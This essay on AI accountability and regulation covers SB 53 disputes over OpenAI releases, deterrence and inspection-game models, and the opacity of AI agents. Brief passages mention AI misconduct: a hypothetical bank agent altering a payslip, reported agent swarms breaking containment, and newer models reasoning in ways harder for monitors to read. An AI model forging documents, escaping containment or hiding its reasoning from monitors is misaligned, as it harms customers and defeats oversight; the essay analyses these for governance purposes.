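# Accountability for complex AI systems: why regulation depends on it and why effective mechanisms are hard to build

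## What accountability is, and the argument that regulation depends on it

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In artificial intelligence (AI), the party that must explain itself is usually a company that builds or uses an AI system, and the other may be a regulator, a court, a company's board or the public. Accountability has become more important as governments write rules for AI, because a rule has little force if nobody can find out whether a company followed it.

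California provided an early test. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose models and requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. In the system card, the safety report that comes with a release, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's own framework attaches extra safeguards to a High rating to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that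 OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI denied any breach. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. The company judged from proxy tests and its own experts' opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

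Only California's attorney general can enforce the act, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. To bring a case, the attorney general's staff would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence means, establish whether the model has an ability that nobody can yet measure well, and find out which safeguards were running inside the company on the day of release. Lawyers routinely interpret disputed sentences, but measuring autonomy is a research problem, and many of the people best placed to work on it are employees of the company under suspicion. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

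A later dispute was much easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 (in preview and final form) and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anyone can confirm from the system cards that the tiers are missing, but outsiders cannot see whether the company assigned them privately. How hard it is to find a breach therefore depends a good deal on what the company promised.

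### Actor, forum and consequences

Most of this literature starts from Mark Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was writing about the European Union, where people complained of "accountability deficits" without agreeing on what counted as one. He thought the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relation with two parties, which he called the actor and the forum. The actor must explain what it did and defend it to the forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and consequences may follow.

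Bovens divides the giving of an account into three stages. First the actor tells the forum what it did, usually with reasons and excuses if something failed. Then the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally the forum judges. In the February dispute OpenAI supplied information when it published a framework and a system card. It also answered a journalist's questions, but it chose to do so and decided how much to say. A subpoena removes that choice, and on September 29, 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI as part of a wider investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) connects the investigation with an event it calls the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data.

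Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens includes them, but he requires only that consequences be possible, since an actor that knows it could face them will behave differently from one that is merely sharing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to fine anyone can still obtain redress, and because bad publicity can end a career. The forum that judges need not be the one that punishes. National audit offices expose waste and leave parliament to act on their findings, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty but not impose one.

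One actor usually faces several forums. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, and warns that each asks for different information and applies its own criteria. He doubts that social forums, made up of interest groups and the public, always count as accountability forums, because they often cannot judge with authority or impose consequences. The Midas Project, for example, can read, compare and publicise information, but it cannot make OpenAI hand over a test log.

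Claudio Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, carry Bovens's relation over to AI and ask what has to be in place before it can exist. They name three conditions:

- **Authority recognition.** Both sides accept that the forum may call the actor to account, and accept the standards and procedures it will use. Otherwise a report is a favour.
- **Interrogation.** Someone other than the actor examines the conduct. A company that answers only to itself is not accountable.
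- **Limitation of power.** The forum's monitoring restrains the actor from using its powers however it likes.

They derive these conditions from delegation, as when citizens entrust tasks to a public servant. Delegation doesn't describe a frontier developer well, because no public body asked OpenAI to build its models. Bovens's version avoids this problem because it allows an actor to be accountable to a forum, such as a court, that it never acted for.

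Novelli and colleagues also separate four goals that lawmakers may have in mind when they call for accountability. Compliance binds the actor to a standard. Report ensures that the actor records its conduct and can explain it. Oversight means examining the information, obtaining evidence and evaluating the conduct. Enforcement attaches consequences to the result. A law can pursue some of these goals and neglect others. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California's act binds companies to their commitments but includes no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, views the act more favourably, as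 a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. Yet it also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which brings it closer to ARI's account of the facts.

### What accountability is not

Several neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and each names something that can exist without it.

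**Responsibility** concerns who did a thing and whether they deserve praise or blame for it. An engineer who skips a safety test and later reproaches herself is responsible, but she is not accountable if nobody can require her to explain. Conversely, Novelli and colleagues point out that under strict liability a party may have to answer for harm without being morally at fault. Philosophers disagree about how the two ideas connect. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) contrasts a school that makes responsibility a precondition of accountability with Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do.

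**Liability** is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise put it right. If a software company compensates an injured customer under a confidential settlement, it has met its liability, but no forum has learned what went wrong. A public trial of the same claim could amount to accountability, because the company would have to answer questions and a court would judge the answers.

**Transparency** means that information is open to view. Lechterman recounts that Reddit once published the code behind its content moderation, and leading computer scientists disagreed about what the code meant. The information was public, but nobody had the task of questioning Reddit about it. Bovens treats openness only as a prerequisite for accountability, one that may supply a forum with material.

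**Human oversight** means that a person monitors or approves what an AI system does. A loan officer who signs off every refusal that a system recommends is "in the loop". But if applicants cannot demand reasons and no regulator examines the files, the bank is still not accountable to anyone. Lechterman adds that people tend to trust machine judgements too readily, so the officer's approval may also be a weak form of control. An oversight mechanism, by contrast, is any standing arrangement that lets a forum get information about an actor, judge it or have power over it.

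Accountability checks conduct against a standard but cannot supply that standard, a limit its advocates sometimes forget. Lechterman gives the example of an official who faithfully carries out a genocidal regime's orders and is, in many respects, perfectly accountable. He argues that an account can work only if the parties agree on who owes what to whom and by which standard, and if the actor is able to give the account. Both conditions caused trouble in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework required and nobody had a reliable test for the ability on which OpenAI's defence rested.

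### Regulation as three tasks

Regulation is commonly divided into setting standards, gathering information about whether people meet them, and changing the behaviour of those who do not. Novelli and colleagues cite Rubenstein, who divides accountability in a very similar way, into setting standards, gathering information and imposing sanctions. This overlap explains why the two subjects are so hard to keep apart. Under Bovens's definition, accountability contributes mainly to gathering information and changing behaviour, because it brings information to a forum and gives the actor a reason to change.

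That reason applies even before anyone has broken a rule. Accountability is retrospective, as Bovens says, but actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust in advance. A developer that expects hard questions about its safeguards after a release has a motive to install them beforehand. Without that expectation, its only motives would be conscience and commercial interest.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, argues in *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) that information about AI systems and evaluations of them feed into liability, regulatory enforcement and markets, through which companies face consequences. A companion page, *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), warns that regulators may find AI systems' behavior hard to understand and predict, and that this opacity makes legal requirements hard to enforce.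 NTIA claimed that more information and better evaluations would make regulators' jobs easier, but did not say that regulation is impossible without new institutions.

### The argument in four premises

The stronger claim, that regulation depends on accountability mechanisms made for the purpose, needs more steps:

1. Rules change conduct only if someone finds, judges and sanctions breaches often enough.
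2. Complex AI systems defeat the ordinary means of finding and judging breaches.
3. Regulation of these systems therefore depends on purpose-built mechanisms, such as audits by outside bodies, rules of evidence, incident investigation and licensing.
4. Such mechanisms are hard to make effective, for reasons that can be listed.

Evidence that companies follow unenforced rules about as faithfully as enforced ones would refute premise 1. They might do so out of habit, professional pride or fear for their reputation. But Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so on his reading a company that behaves well because it fears it confirms the premise. If only fines and court orders count, the premise is stronger and much easier to refute. The premise also needs a figure for "often enough", or at least a way to set one, because a rare but ruinous penalty may deter as well as a frequent small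 one.

A complex system here is one whose behaviour nobody can work out by examining its parts separately. Opacity is a forum's inability to see or understand how a system works, whether because of secrecy, lack of skill or the nature of the system. Premise 2 is a claim about rates, so neither of the OpenAI disputes can settle it. It would be false if investigators using ordinary means, such as reading documents, hearing complaints, protecting whistleblowers and issuing subpoenas, proved breaches by AI companies about as often as they do in industries with well-understood products. It might also hold for some rules and not others. Unlike the safety of a model, whether a company ran a test is a question about people and records, so investigators may be able to answer it with a subpoena even when no one can explain the model.

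The third premise is an inference, and it can be false even if both earlier premises are true. It assumes that lawmakers cannot avoid the hard question, but sometimes they can. Cities such as San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle have temporarily banned facial recognition, and an inspector can enforce such a ban by checking whether an agency uses the software, without understanding how it works. For decisions like criminal sentencing, Lechterman suggests that restricting AI may be wiser than demanding explanations from it, though he is wary of broad bans because they give up the benefits along with the risks. If simple prohibitions, or existing agencies with more staff and money, could control the serious dangers without unacceptable drawbacks, regulation would not depend on new mechanisms.

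In premise 4, an effective mechanism is one that detects most breaches, raises few false alarms, covers the conduct that matters, works in time and leads to consequences. One obstacle is a lack of legal powers and skill. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, whom NTIA quotes, wrote in 2023 that many US agencies lack the authority to make companies retain data, code and models or to subpoena them, and lack the technical ability to audit the systems. California's subpoena shows that some authorities do have such powers. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies both grade their own work and write the standards for the grading. Lechterman adds the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people or firms each contribute a part. An examiner's independence may also depend on who pays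 for the work. A single mechanism that met all five criteria for years, at a price somebody was willing to pay, would be strong evidence against the premise. The premise would also lose much of its force if the obstacles turned out to be no worse than those in finance or aviation, because building the mechanisms would still be hard, but in a way governments have dealt with before.

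## How well a mechanism must work before rules change conduct

The first premise is that rules change conduct only if someone finds, judges and sanctions breaches often enough. Economists who study law enforcement have a method for working out how often that is. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated breaking a law like any other choice under uncertainty: a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment and a third variable that covers all other influences, including the person's willingness to break the law. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary, and it also applies easily to a company deciding whether to skip a safety test.

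### The deterrence condition

Becker's probability of conviction bundles together several steps that can fail separately. Splitting it up gives the following quantities:

- *p* is the chance that someone examines the company.
- *d* is the chance that the examiner detects a breach if there is one.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the examiner reports a breach if there is none.
- *s* is the chance that a finding leads to a sanction.
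- *F* is the penalty.
- *B* is what the company gains from the breach.

A company that breaks the rule gains B and expects to pay p·d·s·F. A company that keeps the rule gains nothing, but it still expects to pay p·f·s·F, because the examiner sometimes accuses the innocent. Breaking the rule is therefore the worse choice when B − p·d·s·F is less than −p·f·s·F, which rearranges to:

p·s·F·(d − f) > B

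Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, state the same condition in terms of two types of legal error, missed breaches and false alarms, and credit Ivan Png's 1986 work with the point that both weaken deterrence. A one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate weakens deterrence as much as the same rise in the rate of missed breaches, because it raises the expected fine for a company that obeys the rule. If d equals f, the company expects the same fine whatever it does, so even an enormous penalty gives it no reason to comply.

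Suppose an examiner visits every company (p = 1), detects half of all breaches (d = 0.5) and wrongly accuses one compliant company in ten (f = 0.1). Half of the findings lead to a sanction (s = 0.5), and the penalty is $1 million. These figures are invented for illustration. The left side of the condition is then 1 × 0.5 × $1 million × (0.5 − 0.1), or $200,000. A company that expects to gain more than that by breaking the rule will, on average, come out ahead even after penalties.

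The $1 million penalty is realistic because it is California's maximum per violation and Illinois's cap for a first violation, which rises to $3 million for later ones, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $200,000, the expected penalty, about every minute and a half. Revenue overstates what the company could gain from a breach, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and no single breach would bring in all its sales. Still, if skipping a test let a developer of this size release a model sooner, a gain of just over 0.1% of one day's revenue would exceed the expected penalty.

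Better examiners could not close this gap. Even with perfect detection, no false alarms and a guaranteed sanction, the left side of the condition rises only to the fine, F, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. For the largest developers, then, the size of the fine limits deterrence before the quality of the audit does. That could change if a court counted one course of conduct as many violations, or if customers and investors reacted to a finding far more strongly than the state does.

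The textbook remedy is a larger fine. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an agency that catches 25% of offenders and fines them $4,000 can raise the fine to $10,000, catch only 10%, and save on inspectors while the expected fine stays at $1,000. Taken to the limit, this reasoning favours a ruinous fine that almost nobody pays. Becker mentioned one drawback, that judges or juries may become unwilling to convict, which lowers the chance that an offender is punished. False alarms are another drawback, because people who obey a law often far outnumber those who break it, and a very large fine exposes many of them to a serious risk. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that this can justify a substantially lower fine.

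A penalty can also grow with the gain. *Position* (2026), a paper on companies that train AI models on data they had no right to use, argues that a firm that pays a manageable penalty and keeps the model has made a rational bargain. Making firms hand back the gain would not deter them either, because a company that expects to be caught one time in four would still keep three quarters of the gain on average. *Position* therefore favours remedies that apply to the model itself, and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against Everalbum as a precedent. Deleting a model can cost a developer much more than it gained from the breach, because it also loses the money it spent lawfully on training.

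Regulators who cannot raise the penalty can examine companies more often or more skilfully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies this kind of model to India's data-protection rules, gives the example of an auditor who can inspect 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, in one audit. Over three annual audits it is 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69. The paper recommends improving detection and aiming inspections at the riskiest controls, since the length of the audit cycle matters less.

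The three-year figure assumes that each audit has an independent chance of spotting the deficiency. If the auditor's method cannot detect a certain kind of defect, repeating the audit will not reveal it. The three audits then have about a 0.63 chance of success, and no number of audits can raise it above 0.8. An examiner who misses half of the breaches in an AI model because no suitable test exists could visit every month and still miss half of them.

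### When most findings are wrong

False alarms cause a second problem, which depends on how common breaches are. If the company is in breach in 5% of 1,000 examinations, an examiner with the same error rates as before catches 25 of the 50 breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 95 of the other 950 examinations. Only about one in five of the 120 findings is real.

An attorney general who knows this will hesitate to act on a finding alone, so s is unlikely to stay at 0.5. Perfect detection would raise the share of findings that are real to only about a third, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to nearly three quarters. In the deterrence condition, a one-point change in d matters as much as a one-point change in f, but a forum deciding whether to believe a finding should care much more about f, at least while most companies comply.

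The natural response is to sanction a company only if two examiners, whose mistakes are independent, both report a breach. More than half of the surviving findings are then real. But the chance of catching a breach drops to 0.25 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01, so the penalty deters only breaches worth less than $120,000. The second examination improves deterrence only if s rises from 0.5 to more than about 0.83, which may well happen if prosecutors and courts trust the confirmed findings.

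The number of mistakes is a poor guide to how well a mechanism deters. The single examiner errs in 12% of cases, with 25 missed breaches and 95 false accusations per thousand. A forum that never accused anyone would err in only 5% of cases but would deter nobody. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* similarly argues that the common law's standard of proof may well provide the strongest incentive to behave properly but does not minimise expected error, contrary to what legal scholars usually suppose. The higher standard in civil-law countries may instead reflect a compromise between incentives and the wish to avoid mistakes for their own sake. Lawmakers who set the burden of proof for AI cases face the same choice, which is partly moral because a rule that deters well may also penalise companies that did nothing wrong.

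### A regulator that chooses when to look

The calculations so far treat p as fixed, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this is a mistake because police and regulators respond to the people they watch. If drivers never speed, the police move to other work. Once the police have left, drivers speed, and the police return. Game theorists call this an inspection game. It has no stable outcome in which each side always does the same thing, so drivers speed some of the time and police patrol some of the time.

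The stable rate of breaches follows from the regulator's side of the game. Let c be the cost of an inspection and v the value to the regulator of detecting a breach, and suppose that false alarms earn it nothing. If companies break the rule with probability b, an inspection brings the regulator b·d·v on average. When this exceeds c the regulator inspects everyone and companies stop offending, and when it falls below c the regulator stays at home and they all offend. The only rate that lasts is the one at which inspecting just pays for itself:

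b = c/(v·d)

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) derives the version in which an inspection always detects a violation if there is one. The rate is then the cost of inspecting divided by the reward for a detection.

In this formula, complexity raises the breach rate by making inspections more expensive and less likely to detect breaches. Suppose a regulator values detecting a breach at $2 million, and that inspecting a simple product costs $200,000 and detects 80% of breaches. The equilibrium breach rate is 12.5%. For a complex system, an inspection might cost twice as much and detect half as many breaches, which would raise the rate to 50%. If the cost doubled again, to $800,000, the regulator would have no reason to inspect, because an inspection would no longer pay even if every company were in breach.

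Neither B nor F appears in the formula, so Tsebelis concluded that a higher penalty does not change the breach rate and only lets the regulator inspect less often. Rewards for good conduct have the same effect. Tsebelis applied the result to regulated industries and advised anyone who wants fewer breaches to change the regulator's payoffs, which here means lowering c or raising v.

The result holds only when the penalty is large enough to deter a company that is certain an examiner will come. If B exceeds s·F·(d − f), the company offends anyway, and there is no mixing to analyse. Tsebelis made this point about economic sanctions between countries, where a country always misbehaves if the penalty is smaller than the benefit. Large AI developers facing a $1 million cap may well be in that position. If so, raising the cap would matter a great deal until it passed the threshold, and much less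 afterwards.

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory at the University of Leipzig with 196 people, half of whom could steal from one another while the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft brought 5 points, and the penalty for a detected theft was either 6 points or 25. According to the theory, people would steal half the time under either penalty, and the harsher one would reduce inspections from 83% to 20%. The harsher penalty actually reduced both, and it reduced theft more than inspections. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment works because people do not reason as strategically as the theory requires. A company that employs lawyers and economists may behave more as the theory predicts, but the experiment did not test this. Evidence from ordinary crime is also inconclusive. Tsebelis regarded the effect of frequent enforcement as established, but he quoted a 1978 review for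 the US National Academy of Sciences that found the evidence on penalties too weak to support a policy conclusion.

One way out of the cycle is for the inspector to announce a strategy in advance and commit to it, a case discussed in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002). A law that requires an audit every year commits the regulator in this way, because the audit goes ahead even when everyone seems to be behaving. But the law fixes only p, and the auditor still decides how hard to look. An auditor who expects to find nothing may put in less effort, which lowers d.

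Companies can also lower d. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) describes firms in environmentally risky industries that could set up "sanitised areas", parts of a plant that exist only to be shown to inspectors. The higher the penalty, the more a company saves by concealment. A heavier fine can therefore lower the detection rate it depends on, unless the law also punishes concealment.

The remaining quantity, v, depends on whether anyone rewards a regulator for doing its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, AI developers and regulators as populations that gradually adopt whichever behaviour benefits them most. In the model, safe development becomes common only if regulators have an incentive to regulate well. Governments can create this incentive by recognising and rewarding effective regulators, provided the AI system is not too risky for users. Users can also create it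 by refusing to adopt AI systems when regulators are ineffective, provided regulation does not cost too much. This is difficult for users, who have to judge the regulator without being able to judge the system.

### Companies that comply anyway

Plenty of companies obey rules that are only weakly enforced, and Becker allowed for this by including "law-abidingness" in the model. Let N be the dollar value of the harm a breach does to the company even if nobody finds out, such as the discomfort of its engineers or the resignation of a safety team. The condition becomes p·s·F·(d − f) + N > B. If a breach is worth $1 million and N is $850,000, the weak mechanism in the worked example is enough, and if N exceeds B, no mechanism is needed.

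Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the best-known evidence that N can be large. Tyler surveyed residents of Chicago and found that belief in the law's legitimacy was a better predictor of whether they obeyed it than fear of getting caught. People were also more willing to accept authorities they thought treated them fairly. This is evidence against the claim that only sanctions matter, but it concerns individuals and everyday laws. A frontier developer is an organisation with investors and rivals, and competition may increase B without changing N. Goodwill also does not settle what a rule requires. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI maintained that it was following its own framework, and a company can sincerely believe this and still be wrong.

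Unlike conscience, reputation depends on detection, because the public has to learn of a breach before it can think less of the company. Reputational loss therefore belongs with F, and the same detection errors weaken its effect. Customers may have a more direct influence. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI provider's model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally increases the provider's investment in safety. This can make some breaches unprofitable without any regulator. However, it covers only costs to paying customers, who would not bear most of the harm from, say, a cyberattack on strangers. In the same model, audits and fines can raise safety investment further but slow adoption, and this result assumes perfect enforcement.

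In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion, move on to warnings and fines if a company does not cooperate, and revoke its licence only as a last resort. They pictured these responses as a pyramid, with most of the activity at the bottom. The approach suits a field in which most findings are wrong, because a conversation with an innocent company does little harm. It also avoids treating well-meaning companies as suspects, which might reduce N. But the regulator must be able to tell whether a company has actually changed its conduct, and a regulator with a poor d cannot tell when to escalate. It also needs a severe final penalty, and a $1 million fine is not severe enough.

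Companies sometimes comply with rules even when the expected fine is small. A model by Harrington, described in Cason and Gangadharan (2006), helps explain why. In the model, an agency sorts firms into two groups according to their record and treats one group more severely. A firm in the favoured group has a reason to comply even when compliance costs more than the expected penalty in any single period, because a detected breach would also bring years of closer scrutiny. This helps regulators where politics keeps fines low, as in the US states that limited environmental penalties to amounts such as $5,000 a day. Such compliance depends on a forum that keeps records and acts on them, although it looks voluntary to someone who counts only the fines.

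These arguments weaken the strict form of premise 1. The state does not need to punish many breaches if companies are fairly willing to comply and expect a bad record to count against them later. But the arguments do much less to show that nobody needs to detect breaches.

### Rules that need less judgement

Lawmakers can also choose rules that are easier to check. Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that the United States and the European Union have converged on risk regulation, which usually aims to reduce a technology's harm on the assumption that people will adopt it. Other approaches range from precautionary bans to class-action lawsuits, and under some of them a forum has to judge much less about how carefully a company behaved.

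An inspector enforcing a ban on a visible use, such as the city bans on facial recognition, might detect 95% of breaches and wrongly flag 1% of compliant cases. With the other figures as before, a $1 million penalty deters breaches worth up to $470,000, and if 5% of those inspected are in breach, about five in six findings are correct. Courts would probably sanction such clear breaches more often too. Someone still has to look for the forbidden software and act on what they find, so bans are evidence against premise 3 but not premise 1. Bans may also address only some AI dangers, because a rule that forbids "unsafe" models requires the inspector to judge behaviour again, which removes the advantage.

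An authority can levy a tax without establishing fault. It measures something, such as pollution, and sends a bill. The measurement must still be honest, and Heyes cites a 1984 model in which firms evade a pollution tax by hiding some of their emissions. A tax on the computing power used to train AI models would face the same difficulty, though counting chips and measuring electricity use is probably easier than assessing a model's intentions or abilities.

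Strict liability is also easier for the authority to apply. Polinsky and Shavell note that the authority has only to establish the harm, whereas under a fault standard it must also work out how the company should have behaved and whether the company did so. The drawback is that the sanction comes only after the harm. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. Fining the owner for using the tank requires an expected sanction of $1 million, but waiting for a rupture requires one of $10 million, which the owner may not have. The problem is worse for AI accidents that could cost more than any developer owns, and it is hard to regulate those without a rule about conduct beforehand.

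Design mandates lie somewhere in between. A law might require every system to keep logs or have a shutdown control, and an inspector can check that the feature is there. But inspectors need tests to find out whether the logs record what matters or the control works in unfamiliar conditions. A simpler inspection increases the risk that companies will install the feature and neglect its purpose.

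## What makes an AI system complex, and what that hides

Premise 2 is that the ordinary ways of finding and judging breaches fail for complex AI systems. How true this is depends on the system. Suppose a bank uses two such systems, a loan model and a general-purpose agent. The loan model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a score. The agent is a language model that can read email, search the web and operate other software, and the bank has told it to help customers complete their applications. A regulator suspects that the loan model discriminates by race and that the agent altered a customer's payslip to get an application approved.

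### Complicated and complex systems

A complicated system may have many parts, but someone with enough information, expertise and computing power can take it apart and predict what it will do. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, puts most traditional engineering in this category. A complex system's behaviour comes from how its parts interact. Paz counts firms, users and regulators among those parts, because they respond to the technology and to the rules about it. For example, if a regulator forbids a bank to score applicants by postcode, the bank may buy a score from another firm that still uses postcodes.

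To an investigator, complexity looks more like a matter of degree than the difference in kind that Paz considers it to be. If the loan model uses twelve yes-or-no facts, only 4,096 applications are possible, and an inspector could test them all, even if the model is a neural network that nobody can understand by reading it. The agent's behaviour, however, depends on what customers write, what websites return and which software the bank has connected, and nobody can list those situations in advance. Complexity only prevents investigators from working out a system's behaviour from its parts. They can still test the whole system, much as doctors test drugs whose action in the body they do not fully understand.

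Complexity is also different from opacity. If a lender scores loan applications with a simple points table but keeps the table secret, the system is opaque to applicants without being complex. The weather is complex even though no one keeps it secret.

### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machines learn and how people reason.

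Secrecy blocks the first stage of accountability, in which the actor informs the forum. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) treats secrecy as something lawmakers choose to protect and could limit. It describes a learning algorithm, used by the Dutch tax authorities for childcare benefits, that disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Officials told families who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

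The usual defence of secrecy is that people would game a system if they could see how it works. Busuioc and colleagues respond with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that gaming a well-designed system serves its purpose. For example, an applicant who pays off an overdraft to raise a credit score also becomes a better credit risk. The argument is weaker for the agent, because publishing a description of its fraud filter would help people get past it. That is a reason not to publish the description, but a regulator can still read it in confidence.

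An official who has the complete model but no technical training will not know what to ask about it. Fixing this mostly takes money to hire engineers or pay outside experts. A competent statistician could examine the loan model, but examining the agent takes people whom AI companies also want to hire. Journalists and academics can also question a system on the public's behalf, though Busuioc and colleagues note that some have had to reverse-engineer secret models first.

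Burrell's third source, the mismatch, remains even when a skilled examiner can see everything. Burrell gives the example of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task that way, so someone can read every parameter in it without learning why it classified a mark as a 3. The forum then has full information but cannot use it to judge the decision.

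An investigator who suspects a human loan officer of discrimination would first ask whether the officer knew the applicant's race. That question is harder to answer for a loan model because, as Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) warn in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, AI systems easily reconstruct such facts from other data. For example, shopping patterns can reveal a person's age or gender. Deleting race from the inputs therefore does not show that the model ignores it. To find out, the bank has to collect applicants' race and use it only for testing, and the law has to permit this.

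### What current systems add

Engineers usually write an ordinary program to a specification, and an inspector can compare the two. Nobody writes down what a trained model will do in each situation. The loan model has a narrow purpose, and the bank can compare its predictions with who later repaid, but an instruction such as "help customers complete their applications" leaves the agent's conduct almost entirely open. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 observation by Elhage and colleagues that developers and users keep finding unsuspected abilities in large models years after training. Without a specification, it is harder to judge what the agent did. The bank can say that it never wanted altered payslips, and the developer can reply that the bank gave the agent permission to edit documents. A regulator or the company itself has to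 write the standard.

An agent's behavior also depends on its tools and surroundings. Paz points out that a model that is low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes when built into a larger decision process. The developer may have tested the agent without the ability to edit files, and the bank may then have connected it to a document editor. The test report would be accurate but describe a different system from the one that handled the payslip. Testing the system as installed and logging every action would close much of this gap.

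Without such logs, the company may know no more than the regulator, and it cannot inform a forum about conduct it has not noticed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that over the summer of 2026 swarms of agents built by leading firms broke containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies knowing.

Frequent change makes questioning harder because the version of the system that acted may no longer exist. The bank might retrain its loan model once a year, while the agent's developer can release new versions and the bank's staff can edit the agent's instructions at any time. A law could require companies to keep old versions and repeat important tests after a significant change.

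Examiners' methods can also go out of date. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A regulator who had approved the bank's monitoring of an older model would need to check that monitoring again after the upgrade.

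### What an explanation can do for a forum

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a forum can get useful explanations from a system it does not understand. An explanation in their sense describes, in terms a person can follow, how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
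- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

A court would ask a loan officer these same questions, and it could get answers without examining the officer's brain. For the loan model, an investigator can resubmit a refused application with only the applicant's race changed. A different result is evidence that race affected the decision. If race is not an input, the investigator must vary whatever information stands in for it, which is harder. For example, to test for gender bias in a system that judges photographs, the investigator needs a second face that matches the first in everything except gender.

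An investigator can also measure how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the model does. Suppose the bank explains a refusal with the rule "income below $40,000". The investigator makes 200 small changes to the application and compares the rule's predictions with the model's decisions. If they agree in 190 cases, the rule is 95% faithful for applications close to this one, and the investigator can look into the ten exceptions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulation could require explanations for a set proportion of decisions, leaving room for more complicated reasoning in the rest.

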